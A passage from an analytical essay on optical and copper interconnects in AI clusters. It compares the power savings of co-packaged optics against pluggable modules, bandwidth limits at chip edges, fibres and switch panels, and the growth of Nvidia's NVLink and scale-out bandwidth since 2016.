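In Patel and colleagues' model, transceivers use 17 MW, or 3.9% of the cluster's power. Networking as a whole uses 9%, or about 39 MW, and the scale-out network accounts for 86% of that. Transceivers use 45% of the networking power, and switches use most of the rest.

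Replacing the pluggable transceivers in the scale-out network with co-packaged optics removes 84% of the transceiver power, or about 14 MW. But the optical engines and lasers move into the switches, whose power rises by 23%. Networking power falls by a net 9 MW or so, about 2% of the cluster's total power.

The saving doubles if co-packaged switches let the operator remove a layer of switches. Nvidia's largest co-packaged switch has 512 ports at 800 Gb/s, enough to connect 131,072 GPUs in two layers. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have to split each port into slower ones to stay within two layers. Removing the third layer eliminates switches as well as optics, cutting networking power by 48% and total power by 4%.

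| Change from pluggables with DSPs | Transceiver power | Networking power | Cluster power |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO, three layers | −36% | −16% | about −1.4% |
| CPO, three layers | −84% | −23% | −2% |
| CPO, two layers | −84% | −48% | −4% |

The model does not include a cluster-wide saving for LPO, but 16% of networking's 9% share of the cluster's power is about 1.4%. So on a three-layer network, removing the DSPs from pluggables would save about two-thirds as much power as CPO, and the operator could keep ordinary switches. The savings in money are also small, because the servers cost so much more than the network. Patel and colleagues estimate that CPO would lower the cost of the cluster by 3%, or by 7% with a two-layer network.

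Figures from a working cluster support the 9%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes how Meta planned a 150 MW data centre with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Each GPU has 800 Gb/s of scale-out bandwidth, and the network has three layers of switches. Meta allowed 11.1 kW of switch power for every 72 GPUs, or 8 to 9% of the site's power. If all three layers run at full bandwidth, the formula gives up to 8 MW for the optics, or about 5% of the site's power.

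The network's share also rises in Meta's plans, from 6% in a comparable design with H100 GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, to 8% with GB200s.

The laser maker Lumentum gives a higher range. Urricariet (2026), in *Why Power, Not Compute, Limits AI Scaling*, puts the network at 10 to 20% of an AI system's power but does not show how he arrived at that range. He agrees that computing uses most of the power, but argues that moving data concentrates power and heat in places where they restrict how engineers can lay out the system. That could be true even if optics used only 2% of a cluster's electricity.

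Shainer's slides put optical power at 10% of "compute resources", which would mean that computing uses 400 MW in the 400,000-GPU example, or 1,000 W per GPU. But Thürmer and colleagues put a GB200 GPU at 1,454 W including its share of the server, and a complete rack at 120 kW, or 1,667 W per GPU. The 40 MW of optical power is 6% of what complete racks would use. Optics and Photonics News wrote that the transceivers can use upwards of 10% of a data centre's power. Given its figure of 24 MW for the transceivers, the entire data centre would then use at most 600 W per GPU, which is far too little.

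Transceivers use much more power per server in AI clusters than in older data centres. In Shainer's comparison, they use 2.3 MW for 100,000 ordinary cloud servers, or 23 W each, and 40 MW for 100,000 AI servers, or 400 W each. But each AI server in the example holds four GPUs and, at 1,667 W per GPU, would draw nearly 7 kW.

### How many more accelerators the savings could power

If optics take a share *f* of a site's fixed power supply, removing them would reduce the power needed per accelerator to 1 − *f* of its former value. More efficient optics could therefore let the site run at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as many accelerators.

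| Optics' share of power | Most extra accelerators |
|---|---|
| 3.9% (Patel and colleagues) | 4.1% |
| 6% (Nvidia's example, against complete racks) | 6.4% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 67% | 200% |

Real savings are smaller, because CPO still uses power. Saving 2% of a 435 MW cluster's power would make room for about 4,000 more GPUs on top of 200,000, and saving 4% would make room for about 8,000. The 4% is slightly more than the transceivers' whole share because it includes savings from a layer of switches. Even a network that used no power would allow only 10% more GPUs.

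Nvidia claims three times as many GPUs for the same optical power, not the same total power. With total power fixed, tripling the GPUs would break this bound unless optics took two-thirds of the cluster's power. The Next Platform makes the same point and calculates a factor of 3.3, from 30 W per port with pluggables and 9 W with CPO. In Patel and colleagues' cluster, tripling the GPUs might keep the optics at 17 MW, but everything else would grow from 418 MW to more than 1,250 MW.

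A 3.3-fold power reduction is optimistic for now, even for the optics alone. Lambda's *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us* counts about 655,000 transceivers in the switches of a 128,000-GPU data centre, or about five per GPU. Each GPU also has a sixth transceiver on its network card, which a co-packaged switch does not replace. If that one still draws 30 W and the other five fall to 9 W each, the total per GPU falls from 180 W to 75 W, a factor of 2.4.

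Lambda, which rents out cloud GPUs, installed an early sample of Nvidia's co-packaged InfiniBand switch in 2026 and published its own estimate of how many more GPUs the saved power could run. Lambda lists 3.95 kW for the new switch and 7 kW for a standard one. A cluster of 41,472 GPUs needs 1,440 switches, so the saving is 4,392 kW. Lambda calculates that this would power 3,137 more GPUs at 1,400 W each.

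That is 7.6% more GPUs, nearly twice what removing all the optics would allow in Patel and colleagues' model. Part of the excess arises because 1,400 W is the rated power of the GPU alone, and each extra GPU also needs a share of the processors, NVLink switches, fans and network. The total in Patel and colleagues' cluster is about 2,175 W per GPU, so 4,392 kW would power about 2,000 more GPUs, or 5%.

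The saving of 3.05 kW per switch also looks too large to come from optics alone. A standard switch has 144 ports at 800 Gb/s, and at 16 to 17 W per port its transceivers draw about 2.4 kW in total. Replacing them with co-packaged optics at 4 to 5 W per port would save about 1.7 kW. The rest may come from fans, since the new switch is liquid-cooled, or from comparing maximum power ratings. With a saving of 1.7 kW per switch, the cluster could add about 1,100 GPUs, or just under 3%.

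Lambda warns that the saved power does not automatically translate into more GPUs, because rack layout, cooling and power distribution also matter. The full headline of Mujtaba (2026), *NVIDIA's First Co-Packaged Optics Switch Lands at Lambda, Cutting 3kW Per Rack*, includes a promise of power for 3,137 extra GPUs but omits this warning.

Huang converted power savings into a number of machines more carefully in his 2025 speech. He divided an assumed saving of 60 MW by the 600 kW that a complete future rack would draw, and got 100 racks.

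Saving a few percent of power still matters when electricity is scarce, and Ardestani and colleagues call power supply the most significant bottleneck in AI data centres. But their experience at Meta shows that operators can save more in other ways. Limiting each GB200 to 960 W instead of 1,200 W made room for 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000. Each GPU ran slightly slower, but the cluster's planned performance rose by about 11%. An uneven spread of racks across the electrical system left 5 to 10% of the power unused. Meta eventually installed about 83,000 GPUs because of other constraints, such as the number of ports on its network switches. That shortfall of about 3,000 GPUs is roughly the number that removing all the optics would have added.

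### Why Nvidia kept NVLink on copper

In an NVL72 rack's scale-up network, *B* is nine times as large as in a three-layer scale-out network, but *L* is one instead of three, so pluggable optics would use three times as much power per GPU. At 20 pJ/bit, that is 2 × 1 × 20 × 7.2 = 288 W per GPU, or about 21 kW for the rack.

Huang gave almost the same figure when he introduced the rack in 2024. In Chiang's transcript, *NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, he says that the rack's NVLink network uses 5,000 copper cables and that optics would have needed 20 kW for transceivers and retimers. He misspeaks once, saying "2 kilowatts", before returning to 20. ServeTheHome also reported a saving of around 20 kW, in a rack that draws around 120 kW.

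Adding 21 kW of optics would raise the rack's power to 141 kW, and the optics would use 15% of it. A site that can run 72 GPUs on copper could run only about 61 with pluggables. Copper therefore lets Nvidia's customers run 17% more GPUs on the same power, several times the gain that CPO offers in the scale-out network.

Co-packaged optics (CPO) at 5 to 6 pJ/bit would cut the 21 kW to between 5 and 6 kW. Including the SerDes, a link uses about 5 pJ/bit with copper, 8 with CPO and 24 with pluggable optics.

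| NVLink traffic carried by | Power, including SerDes | Extra compared with copper | Extra as a share of a 120 kW rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 5 kW | | |
| Co-packaged optics | 8 kW | 3 kW | 3% |
| Pluggables with DSPs | 25 kW | 20 kW | 16% |

The energy argument for CPO is weak in the scale-out network because pluggables already work there and use around 4 to 6% of the cluster's power. An operator who never buys a co-packaged switch loses a few percent of capacity. In the scale-up network, the energy per bit determines whether replacing copper is feasible at all. CPO would cut the extra power needed to use light instead of copper from about a sixth of the rack's power to about 3%.

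Pluggable optics would take a similar share of the rack's power in the next generation. Rubin's scale-up bandwidth is twice Blackwell's, so pluggables at 20 pJ/bit would need about 41 kW, or 19% of the 220 kW that Thürmer and colleagues assume for the rack. At 4.4 pJ/bit, their figure for the newest co-packaged engines, the optics would need about 9 kW.

Huawei has shown that a company can build a scale-up network from pluggables if it accepts higher power use. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 processors with 6,912 linear pluggable transceivers across 16 racks and uses about four times the power of an NVL72, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. That is 18 transceivers per processor. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) give 14 in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, perhaps because they count only the scale-up network. They also point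 to China's abundant power.

At 8 to 11 W per module, a range based on LPO savings estimated by Urricariet and by Patel and colleagues, Huawei's transceivers would use 55 to 75 kW, or 11 to 16% of the system's total of about 480 kW. Estimates of Nvidia's computing per watt range from 2.3 to 2.6 times that of Huawei's system. By the bound above, removing the optics would improve Huawei's computing per watt by a factor of 1.2 at most, so most of the gap must come from elsewhere in the system.

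A larger scale-up domain may need two layers of switches, which can use much more power than the optics. Thürmer and colleagues model a domain of 576 Rubin-like accelerators, each with 14.4 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth. In their conventional design, copper connects the accelerators to a first layer of electronic switches, and pluggables connect that layer to a second with a quarter of the bandwidth. Their component figures imply that, per accelerator, the pluggables use about 160 W and the switches use more than 1,000 W.

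The proposed alternative uses optical circuit switches, which direct light from one fibre to another without turning it into an electrical signal. Only the accelerators need optical engines, so the factor 2 × *L* in the formula falls to 1. At 6.9 pJ/bit, the co-packaged optics would draw 99 W per accelerator, and the optical switches would add about 160 W. The whole conventional system would use 1.33 times as much power as this one.

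Some of that advantage arises because the researchers count the power of every port on the conventional design's first-layer switches, although it uses only 40 of 72. Counting only the ports in use would lower the ratio to about 1.19, but that would understate the conventional design's power, since part of a switch chip's power does not fall when ports are idle. The figures for the optical switches are internal projections at Salience Labs, where most of the researchers work. The optical design also keeps its paths fixed while a model is running, so it suits work whose communication pattern the operator knows in advance.

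## How much bandwidth fits on a chip edge and a switch panel

Optical links need room as well as power. Data leaving a chip crosses the chip's edge and then enters fibres, in most of today's equipment through a transceiver on the front panel of a shelf. A link can carry only as much as its narrowest stage allows, so widening that stage helps only until another becomes the narrowest.

### The edge of the chip

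Signals leave a chip through solder bumps on its underside. Patel and colleagues report that the number of bumps on an ordinary package has stopped growing, so designers have had to send more data through each one. From the first to the fifth generation of NVLink, the number of lanes rose only from 32 to 36, while each lane became ten times as fast.

The fastest lanes now in production use "224G" SerDes, which carry about 200 Gb/s of data after error correction. The main alternative is UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express), a standard for joining chips inside one package. It uses a great many slower wires side by side. Patel and colleagues compare the densities:

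| Interface | Reach | Tb/s per mm of edge | Total along a 33 mm edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224G SerDes | Across a board, or up to 2 m of cable | About 0.4 | 13 Tb/s |
| UCIe on an ordinary substrate | Within the package | About 1.8 | 59 Tb/s |
| UCIe on an advanced package | Less than 2 mm | About 10 | 330 Tb/s |

The SerDes figure may count both directions. Patel and colleagues equate it with Blackwell's total off-package bandwidth of 23.6 Tb/s, or 0.36 Tb/s per millimetre over two 33 mm edges. NVLink makes up 14.4 Tb/s of that total if both directions count, but only 7.2 Tb/s one way, which would leave an implausibly large amount for everything else. If the UCIe figures also count both directions, the ratios in the table still hold, but each one-way density is about half as large. As a rough check, Nvidia's Quantum-X switch chip moves 28.8 Tb/s each way from a single die. Standard equipment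 can print chips up to 26 by 33 mm, so the switch needs at least 0.24 Tb/s each way per millimetre of its perimeter. A one-way range of 0.2 to 0.4 Tb/s per millimetre therefore seems reasonable for SerDes.

UCIe is denser because its signals travel only a millimetre or two. A SerDes that drives a metre of cable needs large circuits to repair the signal and wide spacing between its wires. An advanced package places the chips on a silicon interposer, a slab of silicon that can carry thousands of fine wires side by side over that short distance. The wires lose too much signal to go much further. Samanta and colleagues give a loss of 3 to 10 decibels per centimetre for narrow copper on an interposer, compared with 1 decibel for a silicon waveguide. They describe even a 25 mm electrical link inside a package as extreme, although modern packages can be more than 50 mm across.

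UCIe therefore cannot replace the SerDes on a copper cable. It is useful for traffic between packages only if a component within a few millimetres of the chip converts the signal to light, which is the main density argument for co-packaged optics.

Designers can also add more edge. Nvidia's Spectrum-X co-packaged switch surrounds its main chip with eight smaller chips that hold the SerDes, each carrying 12.8 Tb/s. At 0.4 Tb/s per millimetre, the total of 102.4 Tb/s would need 256 mm of edge, more than twice the perimeter of the largest printable chip. The extra chips provide that edge but make the package bigger. It measures 110 by 110 mm, compared with 70 by 76 mm for Blackwell's. On an accelerator, memory also takes up edge space. In an experimental Broadcom design, memory stacks occupy the east and west sides of the package, leaving the other two for optics.

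### Why copper lanes are hard to double again

Chip designers would prefer to double the speed of each lane again, to 448 Gb/s, because they could keep the rest of the design. OIF, the industry body that sets standards for these electrical lanes, began work on that speed in August 2024. According to Gazettabyte, OIF switched from two voltage levels to four about a decade ago to reach 56 Gb/s. That doubled the data in each symbol (one setting of the voltage), so engineers could keep their existing components. OIF kept four levels for 112 and 224 Gb/s, which meant sending symbols faster each time.

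A copper path has to carry frequencies up to about half the symbol rate. Today's 224 Gb/s lanes send 112 billion symbols a second (112 gigabaud), so the path must work up to 56 GHz. Workshop slides from OIF (2025) show that a 448 Gb/s lane using four voltage levels would need 224 gigabaud and 112 GHz. Using more levels lowers the frequency, but puts the levels closer together within the same voltage range, so less noise can confuse them.

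| Signal at 448 Gb/s | Bits per symbol | Symbol rate | Highest frequency needed | Gap between levels, relative to PAM4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four levels (PAM4) | 2 | 224 gigabaud | 112 GHz | 100% |
| Six levels (PAM6) | 2.5 | 179 gigabaud | 90 GHz | 60% |
| Eight levels (PAM8) | 3 | 149 gigabaud | 75 GHz | 43% |

Existing connectors and cables cannot carry the first two. Intel's slides for the same workshop, published by OIF (2025), cite measurements in which today's interconnects work up to about 80 GHz and then lose about 30 decibels more, a thousandfold drop in power, within the next 10 GHz. A later presentation from OIF (2026) attributes severe problems above 90 to 95 GHz to resonance in the connectors. PAM8 would fit under the 80 GHz limit, but its signal levels would be less than half as far apart as PAM4's.

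Six levels (PAM6) may be the best compromise. *Advanced 400G-SerDes Modulations and Equalizers for GPU Cluster in AI Era* (2026) simulated all three formats and found that PAM6 needed the lowest signal-to-noise ratio on paths with moderate loss. Six levels don't correspond to a whole number of bits, so the design encodes five bits in each pair of symbols, using 32 of the 36 possible pairs. The best choice of 32 depended on how lossy the path was.

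In Intel's simulations, a PAM4 link with ample bandwidth could tolerate 37 to 39 decibels of loss between the two chips, but a PAM6 link only 31 to 33. That is a reason to prefer four levels if someone can build good enough connectors. Neither leaves much room for a long circuit board. NVIDIA puts the loss from a switch chip to a pluggable at 22 decibels at today's speed. Losses in copper grow somewhere between the square root of the frequency and the frequency itself, so the same path would lose roughly 31 to 44 decibels at twice the frequency. OIF (2025) calls matching the reach of 224G lanes at 448G "exceptionally challenging".

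In co-packaged copper, well-insulated cables plug directly into the chip's package and bypass the circuit board. Patel and colleagues think this could make 448 Gb/s lanes practical, especially inside a rack, though the package then has to connect to thousands of cables. Nvidia instead doubled Rubin's bandwidth without raising the symbol rate, by sending data in both directions over the same wires at once, at 224 Gb/s each way. It can't double bandwidth this way again, because the wires already carry data in both directions.

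Some companies expect to succeed at 448 Gb/s. The chip designer MediaTek told investors that its 448G SerDes was about half finished (Liu, 2026, *MediaTek sees SerDes 448G as copper's final battleground*). DIGITIMES's *光進銅退更明確？* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the same earnings call, says that MediaTek expects the technology to be ready in the second half of 2027. Patel and colleagues had earlier written that MediaTek expected co-packaged optics to become necessary at around 400 Gb/s per lane. The two positions are compatible if 448G copper covers only very short distances.

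Doubling SerDes speed would raise its bandwidth density from about 0.4 to 0.8 Tb/s per millimetre of chip edge, if the faster circuits took up no more edge. That is still less than half the density of UCIe on an ordinary substrate.

### What the fibres can carry

Optical fibres have to fit side by side, and Patel and colleagues give a minimum pitch (the distance between the centres of neighbouring fibres) of 127 microns. A standard fibre is 125 microns thick, so at that pitch the fibres almost touch. About eight fit in a millimetre, which makes four pairs, since a link usually needs one fibre to send and another to receive. With one 200 Gb/s lane on each fibre, the four pairs carry 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 Tb/s per millimetre in each direction.

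Wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM) sends several colours of light down each fibre. Eight colours at 200 Gb/s each raise the total to 6.4 Tb/s per millimetre. The industry is also working towards an 80-micron pitch, which would fit 12.5 fibres, or 6.25 pairs, in a millimetre.

| Fibre pitch | Pairs per mm | One colour at 200 Gb/s | Eight colours at 200 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 µm | 4 | 0.8 Tb/s per mm | 6.4 Tb/s per mm |
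| 80 µm | 6.25 | 1.25 Tb/s per mm | 10 Tb/s per mm |

The totals in the table leave out the fibres that bring in light from an external laser. Ayar Labs' second-generation engine uses 16 of its 24 fibres for data and 8 for laser light. If every design needed laser fibres in that proportion, and they shared a row with the data fibres, the totals would fall by a third. Eight colours at a 127-micron pitch would then give 4.3 Tb/s per millimetre.

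Each added fibre has to line up with a waveguide to within a micron. The work is still partly manual, and every extra fibre raises the chance of spoiling the part. Engineers can also stack several rows of fibres by using grating couplers, which let light enter through the top of the photonic chip. These couplers lose more light than a connection at the chip's edge and accept a narrower range of wavelengths, which makes it harder to combine several rows of fibres with many wavelengths. Patel and colleagues say the largest array they have seen, from the start-up Nubis, has 36 fibres.

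Faster lanes put more data on each colour. In a laboratory test, *Net 3.2 Tbps 225 Gbaud PAM4 O-Band IM/DD 2 km Transmission* (2025) drove optical modulators at 225 gigabaud from a 3-nanometre SerDes. Each lane used four signal levels and carried about 420 Gb/s of useful data after 7% overhead for error correction. So a chip can generate the symbol rate that 448G needs, and an optical link can carry it. The copper between the chip and the optics is the harder part of the path. The test used lithium niobate modulators rather than the silicon ones in current co-packaged engines.

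Adding colours requires a modulator for each one and a laser source that produces them all at precise wavelengths. Commercial systems typically offer 8 or 16 colours, and the start-up Xscape Photonics is developing a source with up to 64. More colours also make it possible to use slower, more efficient lanes, but slower lanes lose some of the density gained. Ayar Labs' engine puts 16 colours on each fibre at 32 Gb/s each, for about 4 Tb/s in total. At a 127-micron pitch, its 24 fibres would occupy about 3 mm, which gives 1.3 Tb/s per millimetre. That is about a fifth of the eight-colour total in the table, although the engine uses twice as many colours.

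Lightmatter has sampled a co-packaged chip that carries 1.6 Tb/s per fibre, according to Converge Digest's *XPO MSA Introduces 12.8 Tbps Pluggable Optics* (2026). If that is all in one direction, it matches the table's eight colours at 200 Gb/s each.

### Why the first co-packaged engines are no denser

Nvidia's co-packaged switches operate far below these limits. Patel and colleagues conclude that the 3.2 Tb/s engines in Spectrum-X offer no more bandwidth per millimetre of shoreline than pluggables driven by long-reach SerDes. They argue that density would have to rise severalfold before it gave customers a compelling reason to switch from pluggables.

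The Spectrum-X package has room along its edge for more fibres than it needs, so the fibres do not limit its bandwidth. It has 36 engines, four of them spares, around a 440 mm perimeter, or about 12 mm of edge per engine. Each engine has 16 lanes in each direction and so needs 32 data fibres, which would fit in about 4 mm at a 127-micron pitch. The whole package moves 102.4 Tb/s, or 0.23 Tb/s per millimetre of perimeter.

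Each optical lane in these engines connects to an ordinary 200 Gb/s SerDes lane, so data still leaves the chip through the same type of interface. Broadcom's engines carry 6.4 Tb/s each but are two to three times as wide as Nvidia's, so Patel and colleagues think the two may have similar bandwidth density.

An engine designer has three ways to change this. The simplest is to keep the SerDes but use a short-reach version, which takes up less of the chip. The second is to use a wide interface such as UCIe, so that the chip doesn't need to run at SerDes speeds. The optics could then run at the same slow speed as the wires, perhaps 56 Gb/s per lane. At that speed, a single colour would carry only about 0.22 Tb/s per millimetre at a 127-micron pitch, so the engine would need about four colours to match one 200 Gb/s lane. The third is to bring the data out through a wide interface and combine it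 into fast lanes inside the engine. This uses both the chip edge and the fibres well, but the engine needs more complicated electronics.

Most large suppliers are turning to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to build denser engines. Its COUPE (Compact Universal Photonic Engine) process bonds an electronic chip directly onto a photonic one, without solder bumps between them. In TSMC's comparison, this gives more than 23 times the bandwidth density of an engine with bumps at the same power. Nvidia's current engines already use COUPE, and Broadcom plans to adopt it. Patel and colleagues say that Broadcom's earlier packaging method cannot go beyond 100 Gb/s per lane because its connections have too much stray capacitance.

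The first COUPE engines sit on the package's organic substrate, which has relatively coarse wiring. TSMC eventually aims to put them on the silicon interposer beside the processor. Patel and colleagues say each engine could then carry up to 12.8 Tb/s, or about 4 Tb/s per millimetre of edge. A 33 mm edge would offer about 132 Tb/s, ten times their estimate for today's SerDes.

The fibres would have to improve too. An engine with those figures would be 3.2 mm wide, enough for about 25 fibres in a single row. Each of the 12 pairs would have to carry a little over 1 Tb/s in each direction, using five or six colours at 200 Gb/s each. Fewer colours would be needed with several rows of fibres, which are possible with the grating couplers that TSMC favours. A larger interposer also costs more, and adding parts to it makes the package harder to manufacture.

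Nvidia showed a prototype of this arrangement, which it calls optics-on-interposer, in October 2026. Photonics Online's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Gen CPO Prototype With Optics On Silicon Interposer* explains that electrical signals can travel through the interposer's shorter, finer wires instead of crossing the organic substrate. Nvidia also demonstrated eight colours on one fibre at up to 32 Gb/s each, or 256 Gb/s in total. At a 127-micron pitch, that is about 1 Tb/s per millimetre, barely more than a single 200 Gb/s lane on each fibre would provide. The demonstration therefore shows more about how Nvidia might save energy than about how it would reach TSMC's density target.

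Both technologies are still in research, and Nvidia has not announced a date for either. *Nvidia unveils optical interposer chip prototype for future AI servers* (Rojas, 2026) cites a report that describes the work as preparation for needs beyond 2028. By contrast, Nvidia announced in May 2026 that its Spectrum-X switches, which have engines on the substrate, had entered full production.

### The front of the switch

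The standard pluggable module for fast links, OSFP, has eight lanes of 200 Gb/s, or 1.6 Tb/s in total. Two rows of 16 modules fill the front panel of one rack unit, so the panel carries at most 32 × 1.6 = 51.2 Tb/s. The newest switch chips handle 102.4 Tb/s, so they need two rack units of panel. A 204.8 Tb/s switch would need four.

In March, the switch maker Arista (2026) announced a larger module called XPO (eXtra-dense Pluggable Optics), which it designed to remove this limit. Each module has 64 lanes and carries 12.8 Tb/s. Sixteen fit in one unit of an Open Rack, a slightly larger format common in AI data centres. Together they carry 204.8 Tb/s, four times the standard figure.

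Arista's white paper *XPO* describes how the company fits so much bandwidth on a switch panel. Each module contains two circuit boards facing each other, with a metal plate between them. Water at 40 to 45 °C flows through the plate and cools both boards, so a module can draw more than 400 W. At 400 W each, sixteen modules would produce 6.4 kW of heat in a single rack unit. Arista says liquid cooling keeps the components 20 to 25 °C cooler than air cooling would. A technician can still remove a faulty module. This takes a lever because so many electrical contacts grip the module, and the water connectors seal themselves.

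Some of the fourfold gain comes from using more of the rack's width. An XPO module is 60.8 mm wide, about 2.7 times the width of an OSFP module, and carries eight times as much data, so it carries three times as much data per millimetre of width. A row of eight XPO modules is also a third wider than a row of 16 OSFP modules (486 mm against about 360 mm), which raises the total gain from threefold to fourfold.

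XPO could save a lot of floor space. In Arista's example of a 400 MW data centre with 128,000 accelerators, each accelerator has 12.8 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth and 1.6 Tb/s of scale-out bandwidth. The switches would fill 1,408 racks with standard modules but only 352 with XPO. At 72 accelerators to a rack, the accelerators would fill about 1,780 racks, so the switches with standard modules would need about four-fifths as many racks as the accelerators. About three-quarters of the switch racks serve the scale-up network, which Nvidia currently runs over copper, so a cluster that used optics only for its scale-out network would have a much smaller space problem.

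By Arista's own figures, XPO racks use about as much electricity per bit as racks with standard modules. Arista lists 32 kW for a rack of switches with standard modules and 128 kW for an XPO rack with four times the bandwidth. Both work out to about 20 pJ/bit for the switches and optics together, and the data centre's switch racks would draw 45 MW in either case. XPO's short, clean electrical path suits linear optics without a DSP, which could use less power, but the comparison does not include that saving.

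Much of the case for XPO comes from people who sell it. Arista leads the industry group behind the module, and its co-founder Andreas Bechtolsheim co-wrote the Optics & Photonics News article on XPO. The article also argues in XPO's favour that co-packaged optics make repairs and late changes harder. Still, the panel figures follow directly from the size and speed of the modules, and the group now has more than 150 members, up from about 45 at the time of Arista's white paper.

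XPO is not yet in volume production. Futuriom's *Why Arista's New Optical Transceiver Is a Big Deal* (2026) reported that Arista did not expect to start before 2027. DIGITIMES's *Competing Paths in Data Center Optics* (2026) suggests that XPO could still reach mass production before co-packaged optics. Nvidia's first co-packaged switches are already in production, so this could be true only at much larger volumes. The DIGITIMES report also notes that XPO does not remove the physical limits of electrical signalling.

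ServerNews' *Пропускная способность оптических модулей XPO вырастет вдвое* (2026) describes a plan to double XPO to 25.6 Tb/s per module, or 409.6 Tb/s per rack unit, by running each lane at 400 Gb/s. Each module could draw up to 500 W. In October, Cisco (2026) and Nvidia announced a rival called USFP (Ultra-Dense Small Form Factor Pluggable), also built for 400 Gb/s lanes. They claim four times the bandwidth density of 200 Gb/s optics and 1.3 times the power efficiency. The first USFP modules will fit 16 lanes in roughly the space of an eight-lane OSFP module, according to Telecompaper's *Cisco, Nvidia debut ultra-dense pluggable optics with 400 Gbps electrical lanes*. The fourfold gain therefore comes from doubling both the number of lanes and the speed of each lane.

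Nvidia is thus developing a denser pluggable and also promoting co-packaged optics. DIGITIMES's *可插拔光模組外型走向分歧 機櫃設計權是主要變數* (2026) explains that the edge connector on today's modules reaches its frequency limit at 400 Gb/s per lane, so suppliers need a new design anyway. It adds that XPO and USFP are incompatible, which could split the market that has kept pluggables cheap and interchangeable.

### Which stage is narrowest

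Either the chip's interface or the fibres can be the bottleneck, depending on how designers combine them. The table compares their bandwidth in one direction, using the lower figures for the interfaces because the published ones may include both directions.

| Interface at the chip edge | Colours per fibre | Interface, Tb/s per mm | Fibres at 127 µm, Tb/s per mm | Narrower stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
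| 224G SerDes | 1 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.8 | Interface |
| UCIe, ordinary substrate | 1 | 0.9–1.8 | 0.8 | Fibres |
| UCIe, ordinary substrate | 8 | 0.9–1.8 | 6.4 | Interface |
| UCIe, advanced package | 1 | 5–10 | 0.8 | Fibres |
| UCIe, advanced package | 8 | 5–10 | 6.4 | About equal |

For accelerators, the SerDes at the chip edge is the narrowest stage today, but only the scale-up network needs much of that edge. Blackwell's 0.8 Tb/s of scale-out traffic needs 2 to 4 mm, while its 7.2 Tb/s of scale-up traffic needs 18 to 36 mm. For switches with pluggable optics, front-panel space runs out first. Operators can use more rack units, which requires more floor space and longer cables, or buy denser modules once they are available. With XPO, the scale-up traffic of 72 Blackwell GPUs would fill two and a half rack units at the GPU end instead of about ten.

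If 448G SerDes arrive on schedule, they would roughly double the bandwidth of the chip edge, matching that of fibres that each carry a single 200 Gb/s lane. Moving to UCIe on an ordinary substrate would make the fibres the bottleneck until suppliers add a second or third colour. After that, the substrate's wiring would again be the limit, and the optical engines would have to move onto the interposer. There, using one colour per fibre would waste most of the interface's capacity, so the bandwidth leaving the chip would depend largely on how many colours a laser source can supply.

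## Whether optics are keeping pace with bandwidth per accelerator

Better optics limit a cluster's overhead only if they improve as fast as its traffic grows. From the P100 in 2016 to Rubin in 2026, Nvidia raised each GPU's one-way NVLink bandwidth from 0.64 to 14.4 Tb/s, a factor of 22.5. Scale-out bandwidth per GPU grew by a factor of 32. Over the same ten years, pluggable transceivers became 16 times as fast but less than twice as energy-efficient.

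### Bandwidth per GPU since 2016

Nvidia's headline figures are hard to compare. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) points out that the bandwidth figures add both directions of traffic together and that the computing figures assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half the numbers in a calculation because they are zero. Sparsity doubles the H100's rating for 16-bit arithmetic (FP16) from 989 to 1,979 teraflops (trillion operations per second), but hardly anyone uses it. In 2025 Nvidia also began to count each die, or separate piece of silicon, as a GPU, so each of its newer two-die packages counted as two GPUs. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that Nvidia went back to counting packages in December 2025.

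The table counts packages and leaves out sparsity. A petaflop is 1,000 teraflops.

| GPU package (launch year) | Dies | NVLink, one-way (Tb/s) | NVLink as advertised, two-way (TB/s) | Scale-out, one-way (Tb/s) | FP16 (petaflops) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 300 |
| V100 (2017) | 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 300 |
| A100 (2020) | 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 400 |
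| H100 (2022) | 1 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 700 |
| Blackwell, GB200 (2024) | 2 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1,200 |
| Blackwell Ultra, GB300 (2025) | 2 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1,400 |
| Rubin (2026) | 2 | 14.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 1,800–2,300 |
| Rubin Ultra (planned for 2027) | 4, reportedly cut to 2 | 14.4 | 3.6 | Unsettled | Unsettled | Not announced |
| Feynman (planned for 2028) | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | 1.6, later 3.2 | Not announced | Not announced |

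The figures for the older chips come from Nvidia's data sheets. The P100 and V100 have little scale-out bandwidth because eight GPUs shared four 100 Gb/s network cards. Rubin's two power figures are settings the operator can choose between, and Chu and colleagues say that Nvidia considers the lower one more efficient. They also note that Rubin GPUs in eight-GPU servers get only 0.8 Tb/s of scale-out bandwidth. The Feynman entry is a forecast from Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026).

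Some of the growth came from putting more silicon in each package. Blackwell's 7.2 Tb/s is 3.6 Tb/s for each of its two dies, the same as the H100. Per die, NVLink bandwidth has grown 11-fold since 2016, compared with 22.5-fold per package.

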